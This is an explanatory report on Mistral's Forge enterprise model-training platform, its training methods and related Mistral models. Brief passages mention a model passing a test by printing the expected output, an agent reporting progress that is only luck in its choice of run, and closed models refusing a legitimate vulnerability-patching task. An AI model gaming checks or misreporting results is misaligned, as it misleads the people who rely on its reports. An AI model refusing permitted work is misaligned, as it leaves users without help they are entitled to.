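# Mistral Forge: a platform for training custom enterprise models

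## What Forge is and how a company can adapt a language model

Forge is a platform on which companies and governments train language models on their own data. The French company Mistral AI announced it on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, California. In its news feed, Mistral AI describes Forge as a system for businesses to create "frontier-grade AI models grounded in their proprietary knowledge". The customer supplies documents, code and records, while Mistral provides the training software, its own tested methods and, for customers who want them, researchers to work with their team.

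Forge launched on Tuesday 17 March, though some coverage, including VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, dates it to Monday. The same article places the release of Leanstral, a Mistral coding agent, "yesterday", and Mistral's feed dates that release to Monday 16 March. The mix-up may come from a separate announcement that Monday, when NVIDIA (2026) presented a coalition of AI developers that includes Mistral.

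At launch only selected partners could use Forge. TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI launches Forge for building AI enterprise models* (2026) lists six:

- ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines
- DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation
- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker
- the European Space Agency
- HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's public safety services
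- Reply, an Italian IT consultancy

We can't infer much about what a partner has built from its place on this list. DSO's model is older than Forge. According to Mistral AI's *Building sovereign defense AI*, the two teams used development tools that Mistral "later integrated into Forge". Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) describes agents that catch software problems early, analysis of machine logs, and automated product documentation at ASML, which is also a large investor in Mistral. A company could build any of these on a standard model without any training.

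Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded Mistral in April 2023. The company became known for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) anyone can download and run under the terms of a licence. Businesses can run such a model on their own computers, even air-gapped ones, which have no connection to outside networks, and this is a large part of Mistral's appeal to them. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) describes the company pitching its latest model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

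Mistral sold a simpler fine-tuning service before Forge. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that this service gets customers "to a proof-of-concept state" but that they need to go further to reach the performance they want. She granted that existing models "can get you very far", but argued that competitors can buy the same models, so an advantage has to come from a company's own information. That information may or may not have to go into the weights, depending on what other methods can do.

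### Five ways to give a model company knowledge

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, a computer runs text through the model, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(token | the text before it). After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A company can therefore put its knowledge either in the text the model receives with a question or in the weights. Here, a custom model means one whose weights have been trained on an organisation's own data for its own use.

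A bank might have an internal rule that a borrower's monthly debt payments should not exceed 40% of income. A branch manager may go up to 45% if the borrower has been a customer for five years and a regional credit officer also signs. No public text contains this rule, so a model straight from its developer cannot reproduce it and may well make up a plausible one instead. If a customer of seven years applies with a ratio of 44%, the correct answer is that the manager may approve the loan with the officer's signature. If the bank lowers the ceiling to 43% a year later, the correct answer is that the manager may not approve it.

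**Prompting** means writing the rule into the prompt, above the question. The weights do not change, and the only data needed is the text of the rule. When the ceiling drops, someone edits one number and the next answer reflects the change. Few methods work better for a single rule. Prompting is less suitable when the bank has two thousand pages of policy and nobody knows in advance which page a question will involve. Including all of them in every prompt costs money each time, although reusing already processed text lowers the bill. Models are also more likely to miss a detail in a very long prompt than in a short one.

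**Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** chooses the page automatically. The bank first cuts its documents into passages and stores them in a search index. Many systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When an employee asks about the seven-year customer, the software finds the few closest passages in the index and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers as it would in ordinary prompting, with its weights unchanged.

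RAG needs readable, reasonably tidy documents, but nobody has to write training examples. The bank updates the rule by replacing the old document in the index. It can also show the source passage next to the answer and restrict the search to documents the employee has permission to see. The weak point is the search, because the model will answer from the wrong text if the search misses the exceptions page or finds last year's version, which nobody deleted. Some questions also can't be answered from a single passage. For example, answering "Would our credit committee normally accept this file?" depends on familiarity with thousands of earlier decisions, for which five retrieved paragraphs are a poor substitute.

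**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** changes the model's weights. The bank's staff prepare a few hundred to many thousands of example prompts with the answers they want, and training makes those answers more likely. One example could pair the 44% case with the answer "yes, with the regional credit officer's signature". The set also needs examples where the answer is no, such as one with a customer of only four years and one with a ratio of 46%, or the model may just learn to answer yes to questions about exceptions. SFT is good for teaching a format or a habit, such as how the bank lays out a credit memo or when to refer a case to a human.

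Training is a clumsy way to store a number that changes. Once the ceiling falls to 43%, the bank has to find and correct every example that the change affects, then train the model again and test the result. The training itself can take little computation. According to its Forge product page, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, Mistral AI offers Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA setup with a rank of 16 trains two strips of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million (0.8%).

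SFT is part of post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. Two other post-training methods come up often with Forge. In preference optimisation, the trainers supply two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the weights to favour similar answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the bank could have the model draft decisions on old applications and score each draft against the credit committee's actual decision.

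**Continued pretraining** starts from a base checkpoint, a saved state of a model that has already gone through general training. It trains the model further on next-token prediction, using the raw text of the bank's manuals, credit files and correspondence. Nobody has to write questions and answers, but the method commonly needs hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and the model learns little from reading a page once. It would learn the exceptions rule mostly from the thousands of files in which loan officers applied it. It would also learn things that no policy page states, like the abbreviations officers use and the circumstances that tend to appear together in an approved exception.

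Training on a narrow body of text can damage what the model could do before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained only on credit files may get worse at French or arithmetic. The usual remedy is to mix general text, called replay data, in with the new material. A base checkpoint also needs a round of post-training afterwards, because it does not yet follow instructions as an assistant does.

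Updating is even harder than with SFT. The old files still show officers approving loans at 44%, and the weights contain no "45%" entry that an engineer can overwrite. The bank would need new documents and another training run, and even then the model might confuse the old and new ceilings. A sensible bank would keep the current figure in a retrieval index and use the trained model for the rest of the work. Companies can combine these methods more freely than sales material tends to suggest.

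**Pretraining from scratch** begins with random weights, so the model at first outputs noise. It must learn grammar, facts and arithmetic from the training text before it can make sense of a bank's rules. Developers of general models use trillions of tokens to teach these basics. A bank with ten million pages of 500 words has perhaps seven billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token training set. Even a bank that trained from scratch would therefore train mostly on text from outside the bank.

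Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained its flagship model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, which comes to nearly six million processor-hours. A smaller model needs far less. Training from scratch would give the bank control over every training document and over the model's design. It could choose a dense model, which uses all its parameters for each token, or a mixture of experts (MoE), which uses only some of them. Large 4 is an MoE model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. When the loan ceiling changes, the bank would still have to update its model in the same way as any other, because repeating the full training run to change one number would not be worthwhile.

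### The two meanings of "from scratch"

Much of the launch coverage used the phrase "from scratch", which can refer to two quite different kinds of training. Technically, it means starting from random weights. More loosely, it can mean that a company gets its own model by doing deep further training on a finished Mistral model. In the bank's case, that is the difference between the last method and the one before it.

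*Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*, an article on the trade site Techstrong, uses both descriptions. It says Forge lets corporations and governments build models "trained from scratch on their own proprietary data". A few paragraphs later, it says the platform draws on Mistral's library of open-weight models, including the compact Mistral Small 4. Lacroix, the company's chief technology officer, explains that customising a small model lets Mistral choose which abilities to emphasise and which to drop. His remark makes most sense if the small model already exists. The article also contrasts Forge with RAG and simple fine-tuning, and treats both as layers on top of an existing model. This adds to the confusion, because RAG leaves the weights untouched, whereas full fine-tuning alters the same weights that continued pretraining does.

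Mistral's own wording is consistent with both training a model from scratch and further training an existing one. In the announcement text reproduced in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows*, organisations use pre-training to "build domain-aware models by learning from large internal datasets", but the text doesn't specify a starting point. Mistral AI's homepage, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, offers open-weight models to "customize with Forge", which sounds like further training. Mistral AI's *Custom model training* describes a range "from fine tuning to full pre-training" and offers both to extend existing models and to design new ones. According to the same page, HTX fine-tunes pretrained models and is also building its own series.

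Salamanca's interview with VentureBeat also leaves unclear whether every Forge project starts from a Mistral checkpoint. The article raises the question of why a company would train a model from scratch, and later reports that Forge works for now with Mistral's own models, with support for other open-source models to follow. Using a Mistral model could still mean training from scratch, if the customer took only its design and started with random weights instead of the trained ones. DSO is the partner that has most clearly said it wants to do something like this. Mistral writes that DSO needed to train its own models from scratch, and a DSO scientist speaks of training "from the ground up".

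In CIO's *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models* (2026), Tulika Sheel of the consultancy Kadence International expects that only a "small set of large enterprises", those with skilled AI staff, a lot of money and unusual data, can realistically build models from scratch. She recommends fine-tuning and RAG for most others. Her advice leaves out continued pretraining, which costs less than building from scratch but more than fine-tuning or RAG, and may be what many Forge customers are buying.

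A model that starts from Mistral's weights is also shaped by Mistral's training data, including text the customer has never seen, and comes with Mistral's licence. Small 4 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Franzen reports that Mistral planned a custom one for Large 4. A customer that starts from random weights avoids both the inherited data and the licence, but has to find trillions of tokens of training data. A key question about any Forge project is therefore whether training started from random weights or from an existing Mistral model.

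## How Forge works, from data preparation to serving

Mistral AI's product page for Forge divides the work into six stages: data preparation, model training, alignment, evaluation, lifecycle management and inference (running the finished model). The page names many techniques without explaining them, and Mistral's public developer documentation, which covers its other products at length, had no entry for Forge in late November 2026. Most of the techniques are standard, though, so it's still possible to explain how they work and where they tend to fail without knowing Mistral's settings.

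### Data preparation

Data preparation turns the customer's files into training text. This includes extracting text from scans and removing duplicates and superseded drafts. Mistral AI also offers to generate new examples in the customer's own terminology, examples of rare cases that matter in practice, and examples that show the model how to follow company policy.

Synthetic data is most useful for rare cases. The bank from the previous section might have 10,000 loan files, but only thirty in which the debt ratio falls between 40% and 45% and the customer is just short of five years with the bank. A short program can produce thousands more. It draws a ratio, a number of years and a signature at random, then works out the correct decision from the written rule. A language model then writes up each case as an email or a credit file. The answers are right as long as the programmer coded the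 rule correctly, because the language model only supplies the wording.

Many tasks have no such program, so the generating model has to supply the answers too, and the custom model learns any mistakes in them. Synthetic examples also tend to resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of tidy emails may fail on a real one where the ratio is in an attachment. If near-copies of the test cases end up in the training set, the model will score well on the test even if it hasn't learned much.

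Customers of Mistral's older fine-tuning service uploaded a file of sample conversations between a user and an assistant, in the format specified in Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*. Mistral has published no equivalent specification for Forge.

### Training

Training turns a starting model and a large body of raw text into a new base checkpoint. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Forge packages the methods behind Mistral's own flagship models, including how to mix data from different sources and distribute work over many processors. She argued that open-source tools offer only generic configurations, not a "recipe that's been validated". The data mix matters a great deal in continued pretraining because it determines how much replay data the model sees.

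As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token. Training it on the bank's seven billion tokens plus the same amount of replay data would take 6 × 6 billion × 14 billion, or about 5 × 10^20, operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion useful operations per second would need 350 hours, so eight of them would need about two days.

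Memory is a bigger obstacle. A common training setup keeps around 16 bytes for every parameter, to hold the weight, the latest correction and some running averages. A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its parameters in memory, including those it doesn't use for a given token. For Small 4 that comes to 1.9 terabytes, which would fill 24 processors that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the working space for the computation. A dense model with 6 billion parameters would need about as much computation and a twentieth of the memory, but it would usually be less capable.

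Training can go wrong without any visible error. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the bank's files, so it may fall steadily while the model forgets its French. The model may also memorise, word for word, a standard paragraph that appears in 50,000 contracts. In a mixture of experts, the component that assigns tokens to experts may send most of the specialised text to a few of them and leave the others idle. Engineers therefore test general abilities during the run and keep intermediate checkpoints so that they can return to an earlier version of the model.

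Starting from an existing model can save a lot of data. Mistral pretrained Crashtral, a model that predicts how a car deforms in a frontal crash, on 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles. It found that adapting Crashtral to a more finely divided simulation than any in its training data took 18 times less data than training a model from scratch. The ratio for text could be very different.

### Alignment

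Alignment is the post-training that a base checkpoint needs before it can work as the company's assistant. The team has to decide which weights to change and what to reward.

**LoRA**, which trains two thin strips of weights beside a frozen grid, or matrix, W, adds the product of the two strips to W:

W′ = W + BA

In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training therefore adjusts only 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, engineers can add BA into W permanently, or keep it as a small separate file and load different files for different departments.

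The saving comes from limiting BA, which can change the output of W in at most 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts. That is usually enough for a memo format or a tone of voice, but it can be too little for a large body of new knowledge. A higher rank raises this limit but uses more memory. QLoRA, a variant that Mistral also offers, stores the frozen weights in about four bits each instead of sixteen, which would shrink the frozen part of Small 4 from 238 gigabytes to about 60.

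**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

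**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** gets rid of the reward model. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the frozen starting model. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the trainer compares two answers to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. For a better answer "good" and a worse answer "bad" to the same prompt, the loss is:

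loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 2 and lowers that of the bad answer by 3, the loss falls to 0.47 when β is 0.1.

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to give the good answer. If the good answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the bad one's by 6, the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.47. Trainers often add an SFT term to the loss to prevent this.

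**ODPO**, which VentureBeat lists next to DPO, most likely stands for online DPO. (Some researchers use the same letters for DPO with an offset, which requires a wider gap between two answers when one is much better.) In ordinary DPO, the answer pairs are fixed in advance and may come from another model, so training may correct mistakes the current model would never make. In online DPO, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training applies the same loss, then repeats the cycle with the updated model. The bank would need a judge throughout the run, usually another model, and any bias in the judge builds up over the cycles. For example, a slight preference for long answers can make the model far too wordy.

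**Reinforcement learning against a company's own test** scores the model's answers with a measurement instead of a judge. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral helped a hedge fund write its own benchmarks and then trained a model to do better on them. In one widely used form of the method, the model makes several attempts at each task. Suppose it writes eight versions of a short program in a private language, and two pass the checks. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two passing versions more likely because they score 0.75 above the average, and makes the six failures slightly less likely because they score 0.25 below it.

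If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works badly on a language the model has never seen, so continued pretraining or SFT normally comes first. The model may also pass in unintended ways, such as printing the expected output without doing the calculation. The company needs a second set of tasks, never used in training, to tell whether the model has learned the language or only the benchmark. Salamanca gave no scores for the hedge fund's model on either set of tasks.

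Much office work has no such checks, because a program cannot decide whether a legal chronology is good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this problem outside Forge. The company trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on synthetic office tasks, with a reward shaped for each task. Scores rose on all six benchmarks, by 4.1 points on average. On the company's internal test suite, the model also beat Claude Fable 5, and it cost $0.13 per task compared with $8.19. Training cut the number of tokens it generated by only 6.5%, so most of that low price probably comes from the base model. The 4.1-point gain is the better measure of what the training added. It is modest, but notable because this kind of work is hard to check automatically.

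Mistral AI also lists distillation at this stage. A large model answers many prompts, and a smaller model that is cheaper to run learns to reproduce the answers, including any errors.

### Evaluation

The evaluation stage runs a candidate model through a set of tests, which should lead to a decision on whether to release it. Mistral proposes to measure the model by the customer's own business outcomes instead of public benchmarks. Forge offers regression suites to detect drops in performance after a change, and drift detection to detect gradual changes in use.

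Suppose the bank has 200 fixed test cases and has just retrained its model on more loan files.

| Test group | Cases | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan exceptions | 100 | 88 | 97 |
| Credit memo layout | 60 | 57 | 58 |
| Letters in French | 40 | 39 | 33 |
| Total | 200 | 184 | 188 |

The total score has risen from 92% to 94%, so a bank that looked only at the total would release the new model. A regression suite that checks each group, and allows none to lose more than two cases, blocks the release because of the French letters. If the new model fails six letters that the old one got right and fixes none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, which more French replay data would probably fix.

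The same kind of test can catch problems with a third-party model. Salamanca described companies whose products crashed when the developer of a closed model released a wordier version. If the companies had been able to try the new version first, checking the length and format of each answer would have revealed the problem before customers saw it. They could also have avoided the unexpected change, without any training, by running their own copy of an open-weight model, which nobody else could update.

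Drift detection deals with models that become outdated as the world changes. Say the bank fixes the French and releases the model, then lowers its upper limit for exceptions from 45% to 43%. The model now wrongly approves cases at 44%, but it passes every test because the regression suite still lists "approve" as the correct answer for those cases.

The bank can detect this by tracking how often its staff overrule the model. If officers normally overrule 4% of 500 answers a week, they average 20, and random variation will rarely take the count above 33. In the week after the change they overrule 45, which sets off an alarm. Someone then has to read the cases, because the alarm shows only that something has changed. The alarm also wouldn't go off if the officers trusted the model and stopped checking its answers.

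Mistral hasn't published how Forge calculates drift or what triggers an alert, but it documents comparable tools in Studio, its platform for building AI applications. Developers can use them to set pass or fail goals for test scores, run each case several times to reduce random variation, and have language models score live traffic. Forge may well share some of this software.

### Lifecycle management

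After a year, the bank might have a dozen checkpoints, three versions of its synthetic data and several sets of training options, and somebody will ask which combination was used to advise on a particular loan. Mistral AI offers to track models, datasets, training runs and configurations together, so that a customer can trace what changed and return to an earlier version.

Returning to an earlier version of a model restores its old weights, including their errors and outdated facts. If the bank goes back to last year's model because the new one writes poor French, the old model will also give last year's lending limit. The prompts and the retrieval index need version numbers too, or the old model will run with prompts and documents it wasn't tested with.

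Mistral also promises that customers can reproduce a model's decisions. That requires the exact prompt, the retrieved passages, the software version and the random choices made during generation. Even then, small differences in how processors round numbers can change a word and then everything after it, so a stored copy of the original answer is more reliable evidence than a rerun. Good records will also show which models were trained on a customer's file, but deleting the file doesn't remove its influence from the weights.

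The records should feed the next round of training. Mistral's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* mentions active learning, in which the software picks the cases where the model is least certain and experts label those first. This makes better use of an expert's time than labelling cases at random. The bank should still have experts label some random cases, because a model can be confidently wrong.

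### Inference

The last stage puts the approved checkpoint on servers, which may belong to the customer, a cloud provider or Mistral. Speed and cost matter most here, and Mistral lists several ways to improve them, including quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Either one changes the model slightly and may damage rare knowledge, which is what the customer paid to add. So the bank should run its regression suite on the compressed version as well as the original.

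Speculative decoding speeds up generation without this risk. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. Done properly, this gives the same distribution of answers as the large model alone. The speedup depends on how often the small model predicts correctly. A small model that wasn't trained on the bank's abbreviations will predict them poorly, so it may need training on the same data as the large model.

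Mistral AI also offers to enforce company policy at this point, so that outputs "consistently respect internal standards and controls", but it doesn't say how. Common methods are fixed instructions in the prompt and a second model that blocks unsuitable answers, and both sometimes fail. For a rule as exact as a 43% limit, a few lines of ordinary code that check the number are safer than either.

### Coding agents that run training experiments

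Forge is meant for software agents as well as people. According to VentureBeat, its interfaces let an agent such as Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, launch training experiments, search for good settings, schedule jobs and generate synthetic data. An engineer at the bank might ask the agent to improve the model's score on loan exceptions without lowering its scores elsewhere. The agent would start a set of short runs, read the results, generate more examples of the cases the model still gets wrong, and schedule a longer run with the best settings.

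The blogger mathewsachin (2026) describes Vibe doing all this "without a human in the loop". At launch, Salamanca said more cautiously that Mistral was "already testing" how agents could launch experiments. Mistral has published no results from those tests. Its public documentation explains how Vibe edits files, runs commands and asks for permission, but includes no guide to using Vibe with Forge.

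Agents are well suited to searching for settings because the work is tedious and ends with a clear score. Testing three learning rates, three LoRA ranks and three shares of replay data in every combination takes 27 runs. But the top score can be misleading. If 27 equally good models each had a 92% chance of passing any of the bank's 200 test cases, the luckiest would typically score about 96%, and an agent that picked it would report four points of progress that don't exist. Generating new training data to raise the score makes this worse if the agent can see the test cases. The bank should keep a second test that the agent can't read, and set a spending limit before the agent starts.

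### Support for other developers' models

When Forge launched, Salamanca told VentureBeat that opening it to other developers' open-source models was "just a question of a matter of time". Mistral has published nothing since then showing that Forge can train them.

Mistral now runs other developers' models. *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company began with Z.ai's GLM models in August 2026. By late November, Mistral's model list also included one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. This hosting is for inference and is separate from the promised support. Customers can send questions to these models on Mistral's servers, but that doesn't mean that Forge can change the models' weights.

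Forge has expanded to other kinds of Mistral model. Mistral offers fine-tuning through Forge for Timestral, a family of forecasting models that predict series of numbers such as sensor readings (*Introducing Timestral*, 2026). The largest has 209 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards, and can run on an ordinary server processor. Crashtral, another Mistral model, should become available through Forge after Mistral releases its weights in January 2027, and customers will work with Mistral's team to adapt it.

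Mistral has deprecated its older, simpler fine-tuning service and no longer actively supports it. That service had public instructions and a list of models to choose from, whereas the Forge page invites customers to "talk to an expert". A company that only wants to train on a few hundred examples can still download one of Mistral's open-weight models and use free tools. A company that prefers GLM, which Paper Instruments trained without Forge, can do the same with that model.

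## Mistral's enterprise business and its other GTC announcements

On 16 March 2026, the day before it launched Forge, Mistral released two open-weight models, Small 4 and Leanstral, and joined an Nvidia-led group that is building another. A Forge customer could start from Small 4, and Leanstral gives some idea of what further training can add to that model.

### Mistral Small 4

Small 4 combines three earlier Mistral product lines: Magistral for reasoning, Pixtral for images and Devstral for coding. It has 128 experts and uses four for each token, so about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active at a time. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives the figure as 8 billion when it includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The model accepts up to 256,000 tokens of text and images at once, and users can choose between a quick answer and slower step-by-step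 reasoning.

Mistral reports that Small 4 finishes a response in 40% less time than Small 3 in a setup tuned for speed, or handles three times as many requests per second in one tuned for volume, so a customer shouldn't expect both gains at once. With reasoning switched on, Small 4 matched or beat GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on three benchmarks while giving shorter answers. Mistral chose those benchmarks, and stronger open models have come out since March.

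Small 4 is a practical base for a custom model. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets a company modify the weights and keep the result private or sell it. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 238 gigabytes, so four Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each can run it. The licence also lets companies train the model without buying Forge. Mistral AI points customers to Nvidia's NeMo tools as another way to fine-tune it.

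The standard Small 4 is also very cheap. At launch, Mistral charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If the bank sends 3,000 tokens of retrieved policy with each question and gets 300 tokens back, a million questions cost about $630. A Forge project is therefore unlikely to save much money, so it has to give noticeably better answers than retrieval with the standard model.

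### Leanstral

Leanstral is a coding agent for Lean 4, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs as code. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a model can make any number of attempts without a person reading the failures. Mistral released the first version of Leanstral under the Apache 2.0 license and offered free access online.

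Mistral tests Leanstral on FLTEval, a set of tasks taken from a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In launch results listed by the software company Webkul, Leanstral scored 26.3 with two attempts per task, at a total cost of $36. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 23.7 for $549, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650.

The next version, Leanstral 1.5, came out on 2 July, also under Apache 2.0. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), it raised the FLTEval score for a single attempt from 21.9 to 28.9. With eight attempts it scored 43.2, beating Opus 4.6 at a seventh of the cost, though Anthropic has released stronger models since. It also solved 587 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench, for about $4 each, with a limit of four million tokens per attempt. It solved 493 with a limit of one million tokens and only 44 with a limit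 of 50,000.

Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 with mid-training, which is similar to continued pretraining, then SFT and finally reinforcement learning. In one reinforcement learning exercise, the model received a theorem, submitted a proof, read the checker's error messages and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of tokens. In another, it worked in a folder of files, editing code, running commands and filling in missing proofs. A separate program then confirmed that it had proved the required theorems.

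The download page, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, lists the model as part of Mistral's Small 4 family. Leanstral is therefore close to what Mistral sells through Forge, a Mistral model trained further for one specialised field. Its results are encouraging, but few companies have anything as reliable as Lean's checker to train against. Mistral compares Leanstral 1.5 with the first version and with rival provers, so the comparisons don't show how much better it is than an ordinary Small 4.

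Mistral's attempt to find bugs with Leanstral 1.5 is closer to normal company work. Software translated code from 57 public projects into Lean. The model then guessed what each piece of code should do, wrote that down as a property and tried to prove or disprove it. It flagged 47 violations, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, including five previously unreported on GitHub. Lean can confirm that code lacks a property, but it can't establish whether the programmer wanted that property. A Forge customer that trains a model against its own test runs the same risk if the test describes the job poorly.

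### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition began with eight AI developers: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the coalition, Mistral had one of the largest roles, co-developing the first base model with Nvidia. The other members were to contribute data, tests and expertise for the model's later training. Nvidia promised to release the model openly and to base its Nemotron 4 family on it.

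Nemotron 4 still isn't available. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the largest version would have at least a trillion parameters and that Nvidia had not finished training it. On 1 December, Nvidia said that the first version, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, still lists Mistral among the development partners. Two more versions are due later, Ultra for harder tasks and Lightning for low-cost routine ones.

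The licence terms may resemble those of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model that Nvidia released in the meantime under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models.

Nemotron 4 could help Forge or compete with it. Mistral has inside knowledge of the base model, so Nemotron 4 would be an obvious candidate once Forge supports models from other developers. But Nvidia also supplies training data and tools, and IT之家 reports that companies will be able to use these to post-train the models on their own infrastructure. A company with a capable engineering team could do that without paying Mistral.

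### Mistral Large 4

The newest base model a Forge customer might use is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and, as Nolan reports, released the weights on 29 October. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the company trained the model on exactly 3,800 processors in its own European data centres.

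Mistral says Large 4 uses the same environment for training, customisation and reinforcement learning that it offers through Forge. According to *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026), the reinforcement learning software runs tens of thousands of attempts in parallel, with places to execute code, a search engine and tests that check the results. These attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them for training.

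Attempts and training run asynchronously, so a slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest. But this means some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, which can make learning less stable.

After the preview, Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. This is good evidence that the software behind Forge works at scale. However, Mistral's own engineers ran the training, using thousands of processors and tasks that a program can check. A customer with a small cluster and vaguer tasks should expect a smaller improvement.

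Large 4 is competitive with the best open models, but Mistral overstates its performance in places. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model scores 48% on a coding index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, effectively tying GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was also the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But in Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, it scores 51%, behind two Chinese open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57%.

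Large 4 did get the highest score of any model, 82%, on one test in that index, in which models must reproduce and patch a real vulnerability. Mistral AI says several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task. The result is useful to a security team that needs this work done, but it is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

Most companies would find Large 4 hard to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training needs 16 terabytes of memory. That takes 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each, compared with 24 processors for Small 4. The bank would need those 200 processors for only about 14 hours to train on its 14 billion tokens. Using LoRA or distilling Large 4 into a smaller model would reduce the memory needed. Mistral also plans to base a new generation of specialised models on Large 4, and some of those may suit customers better.

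Franzen reported that Mistral was planning a custom licence for Large 4, so a company that wants to sell a product built on a modified version of the model should check the terms before it pays for any training.

### How Forge earns money

Mistral has no public price list for Forge. Salamanca described the charges to VentureBeat at launch:

- a licence fee for the platform
- optional fees for data-pipeline services, such as preparing documents or generating synthetic examples
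- optional fees for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team

Mistral doesn't charge for compute when customers train on their own processors. Customers can also train on Mistral's machines, where they presumably pay for compute as well.

Mistral loses little by giving up the compute charge on a small project. Suppose a processor costs $3 an hour and a researcher costs $400,000 a year. The bank's continued pretraining of Small 4, at 350 processor-hours, would cost about $1,000, while three months of one researcher's time would cost $100,000. But pretraining Large 4 from scratch, which took two months on 3,800 processors, would cost about $16 million at the same hourly price, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

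The embedded scientists may be the most valuable part of the offer, because most companies employ nobody who has chosen a data mix, designed a reward or worked out why training has made a model worse at French. Salamanca said that no competitor sells embedded scientists as part of a training platform. VentureBeat compares the approach to the early years of Palantir, a data-analysis company that placed its engineers with clients.

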